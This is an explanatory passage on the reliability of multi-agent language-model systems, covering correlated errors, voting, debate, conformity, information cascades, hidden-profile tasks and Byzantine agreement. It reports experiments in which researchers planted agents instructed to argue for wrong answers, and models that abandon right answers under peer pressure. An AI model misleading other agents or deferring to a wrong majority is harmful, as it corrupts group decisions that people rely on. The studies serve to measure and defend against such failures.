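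Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this can matter. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing that predicts results from an ability assigned to each model and a difficulty assigned to each question. They then measured only the agreement that these predictions didn't explain. Most correlations between models shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

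However, the method infers a question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that every model fails because of a shared flaw just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. Excess agreement among those models appeared when they added other companies' models, because questions that only OpenAI's models had failed no longer looked hard for every model. They conclude that they can't tell from the Helm data whether the models share flaws. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models clustered more by origin than by the subjects they were good at, which suggests that some of the correlation there is real.

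Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall on the sentence pairs, or 13.5% with finer categories. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to just 2.7 independent votes. This may be consistent with Jo and colleagues' findings, because a pair that is clear to people but that every model gets wrong counts as difficult in their analysis and as a shared error in Kohli's.

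Voting is less reliable under either explanation. In the example with easy and hard questions, five agents produce a correct majority 85.0% of the time instead of 94.2%, even though they share no flaw. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. If each agent is right 61% of the time on hard questions, adding agents will eventually produce a correct majority, but it can't correct a flaw that makes them all wrong.

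### Using different models

A group that runs on several models does better than a typical member, but rarely better than its best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and got 6.6% less error than the average of five groups that each used only one of them. The mixture wasn't detectably better than the group that used only its best model. They then tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none significantly outperformed a group that used only the most accurate model.

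A majority vote of the nine models in Kohli's test beat the best single model by 0.2 points on one set of questions and did worse on the other three. Removing any one of six of the models would have improved the vote's accuracy on the sentence pairs. Choosing models from different developers didn't ensure that their errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair (0.60), compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

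An orchestrator that knows which model is best for its questions should therefore usually rely on that model. If it doesn't know, using a mixture of models protects it against choosing a bad one.

This protection is harder to get with remote agents, because a client can't tell which models they use. Even model names can be misleading. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that one model sold by Google and another sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A client that hired one agent based on each model would learn little more from two votes than from one.

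### Using different tools and evidence

Replacing models doesn't help when the fault lies in the evidence they all receive. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that if voters rely on a few imperfect sources, a larger group can be no more reliable than those sources. The remedy is to give the agents different sources, but the number of sources and how the agents share them matter. The table assumes that each tool misleads all its users 10% of the time, independently of the other tools, and that its users are otherwise right 88.9% of the time.

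| How five agents share the tools | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All five use the same tool | 89.0% |
| Three use one tool and two use another | 86.4% |
| Two use one, two use another and one uses a third | 91.0% |
| Each uses its own | 94.2% |

Adding a second tool makes the vote worse. The three agents on the first tool still form a wrong majority when it fails, and a failure of the second tool now makes two votes wrong. The second tool is more useful as a check. If the agents with one tool all say yes and the agents with the other all say no, the orchestrator can stop and investigate instead of counting votes.

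All of this depends on the tools failing independently. If two stock databases copy the same supplier feed, an error in the feed will make both wrong, and the orchestrator may not know that they share a source.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) offers evidence that varied inputs help. It used one model to identify members of the public among the speakers at council meetings, running three versions of the classifier with different inputs. Each version shared most of its errors with at least one other, but between 24% and 30% of its errors were unique to it. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any version alone. This is a single task, so the case for varied inputs currently rests more on theory than on tests.

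### Giving better agents more weight

If the orchestrator has records of each agent's accuracy, it can also weight their votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that, with two options and independent errors, the best weight for an agent with accuracy p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as in Bayes' rule. An agent with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and an agent with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. Four of the weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can no longer outvote the stronger one, but six could.

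When all the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the result is an ordinary majority vote. Weighting therefore can't help the five agents with the shared tool. The formula would also treat their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared weighted and ordinary votes in 60 sets of results from varied prompts. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points in the seven sets where the voters' accuracies differed most, and by 1.1 points in the other 53. These gains are optimistic because the weights came from the same questions that the voters were scored on.

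When Kohli calculated weights from separate questions, accuracy on the sentence pairs rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The nine models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so there was little difference in accuracy for the weights to reflect.

An orchestrator without an answer key can estimate the agents' accuracy from how often they agree, although shared errors can distort these estimates too. Kohli tried a standard version of this method, Dawid–Skene, which lowered accuracy to 70.7% on the sentence pairs but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another dataset.

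Weights that account for the correlations were unstable, closing about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one set of questions but doing worse than an ordinary majority on another. The best single model beat every method on three of the four sets. Identifying that model requires an answer key, but so does calculating accuracy weights, so an orchestrator with enough graded answers to calculate them could often just ask the best agent.

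## Discussion, conformity and herding among agents

In a simple vote, each agent answers without first seeing the others' answers. Suppose instead that the five agents checking whether a supplier can deliver 400 bearings read one another's answers and then answer again. An agent may correct a wrong answer, which is a *helpful revision*, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which is a *harmful revision*.

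Let p be the share of agents that are right before the discussion, g the probability that a wrong agent corrects itself, and h the probability that a right agent gives up its answer. The share that is right afterwards is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g.

The share of right agents rises above p only if (1 − p)g is greater than ph, meaning that more agents switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. That gets harder as agents improve. If 80% are right at first, there are four right agents for every wrong one, so g has to be more than four times h. With h = 10%, discussion lowers the share from 80% to 78% if g = 30% and raises it to 82% if g = 50%.

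Discussion can also make each agent more accurate while making the group's majority vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and the agreed answer is right 85% of the time, a vote adds nothing to that 85%. A study would therefore find that discussion helps if it compared the result with a single agent's first answer, but that it hurts if it compared the result with a majority vote on the first answers.

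### Debate compared with voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a vote. Five agents running on the same small open-weight model answered questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds. The paper tested three topologies, and the table shows the best of the nine combinations of topology and number of rounds.

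| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single agent, but voting without debate did better still. For Qwen, the gap between debate and voting came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and debates did far worse. On the other six datasets, two rounds of debate in a mesh averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also did about equally well with either method on the two datasets tested. These results suggest that debate added little to a vote and sometimes made accuracy much worse.

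Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect no gain. They treat an agent's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer, and each answer the agent hears from another agent adds a point to that answer's tally. Suppose an agent has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then hears from an agent with the same belief. There is a 60% chance that it hears the right answer and its belief rises to 7/11 (63.6%), and a 40% chance that it hears the wrong one and its belief falls to 6/11 (54.5%). The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 60%.

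An agent's belief is a *martingale* if its expected next value equals its current value. In that case, debate may move the belief in either direction but won't improve it on average. In a mesh, the agents also update on the same answers, so their beliefs become more alike and having five of them vote helps less.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Under this assumption, a good argument can't persuade an agent more often than a bad one, although the main reason to hold a debate is that good arguments should persuade more often. The average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, so these small models apparently behaved much like agents that only count answers.

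To see how much better a debate could do, Choi and colleagues locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which made harmful revisions impossible. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds in a mesh rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the right one and reached 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly below a plain vote.

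Debates between different models have mixed results too. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents exchanged answers and reasoning for two rounds. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of group and dataset. It lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions but in only four on school mathematics. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest change was a fall from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions, in a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents.

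The charts of individual answers show more harmful revisions than helpful ones. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff didn't reduce harmful revisions, and in many cases there were more of them.

Sakib and Das (2026) report a more favourable result in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two open-weight models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, each answered 266 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking, then read the other's reasoning and answered again. Phi-3 corrected 37 of its 45 wrong answers and changed 6 of its 221 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 95%. Gemma 2 corrected 14 of 21 and changed 10 of 245 to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 92% to 94%. However, Gemma 2 got one fewer networking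 question right after reading Phi-3's reasoning than before.

These results contradict the others less than they seem to. Sakib and Das compared each agent with its own first answer, and Phi-3 had the most to gain because it was reading the work of a better model, Gemma 2. Asking Gemma 2 instead would have given most of the same improvement. The mathematics debates run by Wynn and colleagues show a similar pattern. Two Llama agents and one GPT-4o mini agent reached 92.8% after debating, far above the 76.4% of a single Llama agent but no better than the 93.2% of GPT-4o mini alone.

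### Agents that follow the group

*Conformity* means changing an answer because others agree on a different one. In a live debate, this is hard to distinguish from being persuaded by a good argument. Researchers can separate the two by writing the other agents' messages themselves.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After a model first answered a question, it saw the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. In one condition, three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. In the others, all six agreed on either the right answer or a wrong one.

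Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% to 62.9% of initially right answers when all the peers were wrong, while helpful revisions rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% of initially wrong answers when all the peers were right. The paper takes its title from this contrast, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The baseline was the split condition, which already favoured the right answer by giving it three supporters and each wrong answer only one. Questions that a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder.

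*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 larger open-weight models and found the opposite balance. The table compares rates from the studies that measured both kinds of revision. Sakib and Das's agents read real reasoning, while agents in the other studies saw scripted peers.

| Models and questions | What the agent saw | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
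|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, technical quizzes | Gemma 2's reasoning | 2.7% | 82% |
| Gemma 2, technical quizzes | Phi-3's reasoning | 4.1% | 67% |
| Four small models, seven datasets | six peers, half of them right | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Four small models, seven datasets | six peers who all agreed | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| 23 models, general knowledge | peers who all agreed | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| 23 models, graduate-level science | peers who all agreed | 58.9% | 70.0% |
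| 23 models, obscure facts | peers who all agreed | 82.2% | 94.3% |

Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct. Even among the four small models, Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether the peers were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored them, following wrong peers 18.4% of the time and right peers 5.0% of the time.

The 23 models were most easily swayed on obscure facts, where they had no way to check an answer. This is partly sensible, because an agent that is unsure of a bearing's load rating should give weight to an answer that four others agree on. But it can't tell whether the four looked up the rating separately or all relied on the same faulty tool.

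The content of a message mattered more than its tone. On general-knowledge questions, models changed 18.6% of their right answers when the scripted peers claimed to be certain, 22.8% when the peers simply stated their answer, and 24.9% when the peers gave a one-line reason. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, job titles such as "team leader" made models more likely to adopt the labelled peers' answer, and the effect was about equal for right and wrong answers.

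Discussion also makes agents that are wrong more likely to give the same wrong answer. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had given a different wrong answer switched to it 56.8% of the time. This makes it easier for a wrong answer to win a vote.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one agent made the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. The researchers told up to five of these peers to argue for a wrong answer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When all five peers were honest, the deciding agent's accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but accuracy fell sharply once there were three. With five misleading peers, Gemma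 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

Three of the deciding agent's five peers were misleading, which made them a majority only if the agent left out its own view. Counting its own answer and those of the two honest peers, it could have had a 3–3 tie. Arguments for the wrong answer did more damage when they were longer than a single sentence or written by more capable models. Like other planted errors, these probably did more damage than honest mistakes would, but an agent that has made an honest mistake will also give reasons for it.

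### How a sensible agent can ignore its own evidence

Agents can also go wrong together even when each one reasons perfectly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to two 1992 economics papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In an *information cascade*, people choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. After a while, it becomes rational for them to ignore their own evidence and copy the others.

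Suppose several purchasing agents decide in turn whether a supplier can deliver. Yes and no start out equally likely. Each agent makes its own check, which is right 70% of the time, and announces only its conclusion. The supplier can in fact deliver.

| Agent | Its own check | What it can infer from earlier agents | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | nothing yet | no |
| 2 | no | one check said no | no |
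| 3 | yes | two checks said no | no |
| 4 | yes | two checks said no | no |

The third agent's own check multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, but each of the two earlier checks multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The resulting odds are 3 to 7, so the probability that the supplier can deliver is 30%. The agent correctly concludes that no is more likely, even though its own check returned yes.

The fourth agent knows that the third would have said no whatever its check showed, so it learns nothing from the third agent's conclusion. It faces the same choice as the third, as does every later agent. A hundred agents may announce no when only two of their checks influenced the answers and most of the other checks indicated yes.

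The first two checks are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. This assumes that an agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own check. A long line of agents therefore ends up in a correct cascade with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%. That is better than one agent's 70% accuracy, but about the same as a majority vote among five such agents working independently (83.7%). A majority vote among 101 independent agents would be right over 99.9% of the time.

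Sharing the evidence prevents the cascade. If the third agent had written "My check came back yes, but two earlier ones came back no", the fourth would have known about two noes and a yes, and its own yes would have made the count even. A cascade can therefore happen even when no agent is gullible, but only if messages contain conclusions without the observations behind them.

### Forty-eight songs and 168,480 agents

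Hashemi and colleagues tested how strongly real models herd by repeating the Music Lab experiment, a well-known study of people. In the original, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let website visitors listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors were divided into separate "worlds" and saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

The AI version used 48 newly generated songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each of 13 models supplied the agents for 17 worlds.

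- In one world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw earlier recommendations.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw the running count for every song, with the titles in random order. The researchers call this weak influence.
- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the titles also appeared in order of popularity, which they call strong influence.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The independent world shows how much a model likes each song when it judges alone. To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

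D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

D is zero if the shares are identical. If there are only two songs and each gets half of the independent recommendations, a world in which one song gets 90% of the recommendations has a D of about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Small early leads also decided which songs became popular. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the independent ratings did.

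People's choices drifted back towards the songs that independent listeners preferred. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched those preferences better than the first half. Some AI worlds moved closer to those preferences and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. More agents might eventually have corrected the early favourites, but 720 usually weren't enough.

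Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is only rough. People heard the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded them to keep, while agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Liking a popular song is also not a factual error. The result matters more in cases such as purchasing agents choosing from a shared list of suppliers. If the agents can see how often others chose each supplier, a few early orders could make an ordinary supplier look like the best one.

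### Whether more capable models herd less

In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less from their independent judgment. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

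Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in their position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. In their tests, four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, took turns assessing each invented credit application, and the last agent made the decision. With a small model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors. The researchers conclude that larger models write more convincing reasons, which later agents find harder to reject.

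However, agents can agree almost perfectly without copying each other. Four agents on the same capable model would probably reach the same decision in most cases even if they worked alone. They would also tend to make the same errors, so a later agent could catch few of them. Measuring copying therefore requires subtracting the agreement that would have occurred without it, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their independent worlds.

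Some of the position paper's own figures also suggest that early agents don't have more influence in larger models. If they did, changing the order of the roles should have mattered more in those models, but approval rates varied by 59 percentage points between orderings for small models and by 21 or more for large ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating model size as a measure of capability. Among the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, the number of active parameters had no detectable relation to conformity, but more accurate models conformed less often to wrong peers, with a correlation of −0.64 on general-knowledge questions. The correlation was stronger across subjects (−0.92), so an agent seems to resist wrong peers mainly on subjects it knows well.

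Both sides could still be partly right, because a capable model can be harder to persuade and better at persuading others. Ko and colleagues observed both effects in Qwen2.5 14B, which withstood misleading arguments from the 7B version better than those from its equals, and was also better than the 7B version at misleading others. Persuasiveness didn't matter in the song experiment, where agents saw only counts, but it could have mattered in the credit experiment, where they read one another's reasons.

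The evidence for less herding is currently stronger because it covers 13 models, including several recent ones, and has an independent baseline. Bajaj and colleagues tested four older models on one artificial task. But a model that herds less may still fail to recover from a bad start. Nobody has repeated the song experiment with agents that argue.

### When each agent has part of the answer

Discussion lets agents share information, which voting alone does not. If each agent knows a different decisive fact, they may all vote for the wrong option until they talk. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s with *hidden-profile* tests. In these tests, the facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are spread among the members. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

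*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a test in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The information all four share makes West City and East Town look better than North Hill. They know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, although there is also a driveway.

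Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking that truck. Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice.

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind, and tested 15 models on it. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time on average, while groups that had to pool the facts by talking were right 30.1% of the time. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts.

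People also struggle with these tasks. On three of them, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, while agents that had all the facts reached 73.3%.

To find out where the groups failed, the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they rarely volunteered or asked for them. Weaker groups tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured. In Chu and Shen's experiments with a large lookup table, by contrast, the final agent had the right entry and still failed to use it.

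A company could require full disclosure from a small team, but remote agents have private data and may know thousands of irrelevant facts. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a lighter procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for all three models. Simply asking agents to share all their information helped less, and GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% with that instruction in a separate test on three tasks.

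Anthropic ran similar tests on its own newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and investment, with 400 trials per model. Claude Mythos 5 groups picked the right option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

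The two studies differ on whether capability helps. In Anthropic's tests, stronger models did better, though Mythos 5 was far ahead of the rest. In HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well a group did. HiddenBench compared models from four companies, and those models may have learned to hold a conversation in different ways, whereas Anthropic compared models from one company. The jump to 85% suggests the newest models may be getting better at this, but a 15-point gap remains even with only four cooperative agents.

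### Doubt and openness

An agent that readily accepts what others tell it will also accept their mistakes, but one that insists on its own view will reject correct information that only one colleague has. Anthropic makes this point by comparing its hidden-profile tests, in which only one agent knows about a dam, with its experiment with a lying scout, in which the model had to learn to disregard a bad source. Making agents more suspicious would improve results in the scout experiment but worsen them in the dam test.

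Hussain and Nielbo measured the size of this trade-off. They define *resistance* as the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong answer, and *receptivity* as the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. The researchers tried six ways of prompting models to conform less. Five of the prompts asked for an immediate answer, and all five reduced receptivity on every dataset.

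On general-knowledge questions, the strongest earlier method, Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. If either the agent or its peers must be right when they all contradict it, Reflection improves accuracy in these conflicts only when the agent is right in more than 15.3/(15.3 + 7.9) = 66% of them.

Honest groups will rarely meet that condition. Suppose both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely beforehand, and an agent with 80% accuracy has four independent, equally accurate peers. When all four contradict it, the agent is right only 1.5% of the time. Even if the four all repeat a single source with 80% accuracy, the agent is right only half the time. Extra stubbornness helps only if the others are clearly less accurate or are trying to mislead. It loses more right answers than it saves when equally good agents make ordinary mistakes.

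More careful wording didn't avoid the trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo wrote a prompt that told models to favour neither side and to change an answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of messages between agents, uses a similar instruction, which tells the receiver to change its answer only for a concrete error or better-supported evidence. However, a message that contains only an answer gives the receiver no reasoning or evidence to evaluate.

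Adding a dissenter isn't a general solution either. In the HiddenBench tests, telling one of four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one peer with the right answer made models less likely to follow a wrong majority, while a devil's advocate with a different wrong answer hardly helped.

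Having the model reason step by step before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On questions that depend on memory, reasoning changed little or caused the usual trade-off between the two. Qu and colleagues saw only the trade-off in their smaller models. Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when all the peers were wrong, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction.

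An agent can't derive a stock count by reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool call would serve the same purpose for such facts, but they haven't tested this. Suppose four agents say a supplier can deliver by Friday and a fifth says it can't. If the orchestrator sees only the answers, it should side with the four. If it asks for reasons, it may learn that all four read the same stock count and that the fifth found a notice saying the warehouse is closed this week. It can then look up the notice, however much it trusts each of the five agents in general.

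## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

A language-model agent may give its receivers different answers, although every agent so far has given all its receivers the same one. If two agents ask the stock agent the same question a minute apart, one may get a yes and the other a no, because of random sampling or because the database changed in between. Suppose a *buying agent* orders the bearings and a *planning agent* schedules the production run that needs them. If the buying agent gets a yes and the planning agent gets a no, the factory pays for 400 bearings and cancels the run.

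Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe this difficulty as a story about an army. Its generals surround a city, communicate only by messenger, and must all attack or all retreat, although some of them may be traitors. When a commander sends an order to the lieutenants, a solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

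In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies an input, the lieutenants are the processors that use it, and "loyal" means working properly. A component has a *Byzantine fault* if it may do anything, including telling different receivers different things. This doesn't require malice. In one of the paper's examples, a failing input unit sends a signal so weak that some processors read it as 0 and others as 1.

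### Why one fault takes four agents

Until Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), computer scientists generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The purchasing example shows why they can't. The buying agent hears yes from the stock agent, and the planning agent tells it, "The stock agent said no to me." There are two possible explanations:

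- The stock agent is sound and said yes to both, and the planning agent is misreporting.
- The planning agent is sound, and the stock agent told the two of them different things.

The buying agent receives the same messages whether the stock agent or the planning agent is faulty. It must act on the stock agent's yes if the stock agent is sound, and because it can't tell the two cases apart, it must always act on a yes that it hears directly. By the same reasoning, the planning agent must always act on a no that it hears directly. So when a faulty stock agent tells the buying agent yes and the planning agent no, the two sound agents do opposite things.

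The impossibility of tolerating one fault among three extends to larger groups. If some method let 3m agents tolerate m faulty ones, three computers could each run m of those agents. A fault in one computer would then affect at most m agents, so the three computers could tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Tolerating m faulty agents therefore takes at least 3m + 1 agents, so fewer than a third may be faulty. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as delivery dates within a day of each other, doesn't lower this minimum.

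Four agents are enough to reach agreement when one is faulty. Here the fourth is a *transport agent* that books the lorry. The stock agent sends its answer to the other three agents, and each of them passes on what it heard to the other two. Each receiver then follows the majority of the three values it holds. The table shows the case where a faulty stock agent says no only to the planning agent.

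| Receiver | Heard directly | Heard from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | yes | no, yes | yes |
| Planning agent | no | yes, yes | yes |
| Transport agent | yes | yes, no | yes |

All three agents have the same values, so they act the same way. If instead the stock agent is working correctly and sends yes, but the transport agent misreports that as no, the other two each have two yeses and one no, and they still go with the majority, yes.

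The number of messages the method requires grows quickly with the number of faults it must tolerate. Four agents need nine messages to agree on one answer despite one fault, while seven agents need 156 to do so despite two, because they also have to relay what others relayed to them.

The agents also need enough separate routes between them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a proof that the number of faults must be less than half the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Connectivity is 1 in a star or a chain and 2 in a ring, so none of these can guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine fault, however many agents they have. A mesh can, but it also spreads wrong claims quickly.

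### What signatures change

The three-agent problem arises because the buying agent can't verify the planning agent's report of the stock agent's answer. If the stock agent signs its answers and nobody can forge the signature, the planning agent and the buying agent can exchange the signed "no" and the signed "yes" they received. Both can then detect that the stock agent contradicted itself and fall back on an agreed default, such as not buying.

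With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues' method tolerates m faulty agents in a group of any size, although the problem is only meaningful when at least two agents work correctly. If the agents also combine their own reports by majority vote, the correct agents must outnumber the faulty ones, so the group needs at least 2m + 1 agents.

Signatures would be useful in the purchasing team even if every agent were honest, because they would expose random variation in the stock agent's answers. The supplier would have to sign every answer, not just the Agent Card, and include a sequence number in each so that no one could pass off an old answer as a current one.

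### Agreement on a wrong answer

These protocols guarantee that sound agents agree and that they use a sound sender's value, but not that the value is true. Suppose the stock agent reads its outdated database and tells everyone 500, when only 120 bearings are on the shelf. It has followed the protocol, so it counts as sound, and the protocol requires every other sound agent to use 500. The factory then orders 400 bearings from stock and ends up 280 short.

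Lamport and colleagues point out this limit and recommend using several separate devices to supply any important input, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. That helps only if the devices are independent. If three stock agents read the outdated database and a fourth counts the shelf, every receiver ends up with the same list (500, 500, 500 and 120), and the majority value is the outdated 500.

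*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a theorem about AI agents that vote on whether to approve a change. If enough agents sincerely endorse an invalid change, the group reaches agreement and the change goes through, even though no agent is malicious, every signature is genuine and nobody votes twice.

They also prove that no rule based only on the votes and who cast them can prevent this, because the votes could be the same whether or not the bearings are there. A guarantee needs something more, such as a trusted check, independent evidence or a known limit on how many agents will endorse the same error. A blockchain, which is a tamper-evident record that many parties keep jointly, doesn't provide this either. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or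 its information true.

He and Yu's proposal is to count honest errors separately from Byzantine faults. Let f be the largest number of Byzantine agents among N. Let e be the largest number of other agents that will endorse the same bad request, and u the largest number that will fail to endorse a good one, each with some chosen probability. If approval takes q votes, three requirements follow:

- q > f + e, so that a bad request can't pass.
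- 2q − N > f, so that two contradictory requests can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good request still can.

With ten agents, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, approval should require six or seven votes. If seven of the ten read the same database and it may be out of date, e rises to 7. Approval would then need at least nine votes, but only seven are guaranteed for a good request, so no threshold works. Adding more agents that read the same database raises e along with N. The practical difficulty is estimating e. This requires past decisions with known right answers, and e may change whenever a supplier changes a model or tool.

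### Assumptions that don't hold for language models

The classical bound assumes that the faulty agents are a fixed minority. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, even by mistake, because the other agents can't tell a mistake from an attack. By that definition, nearly every agent will eventually count as Byzantine. For example, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each question, has an 88% chance of making at least one error in 20 questions.

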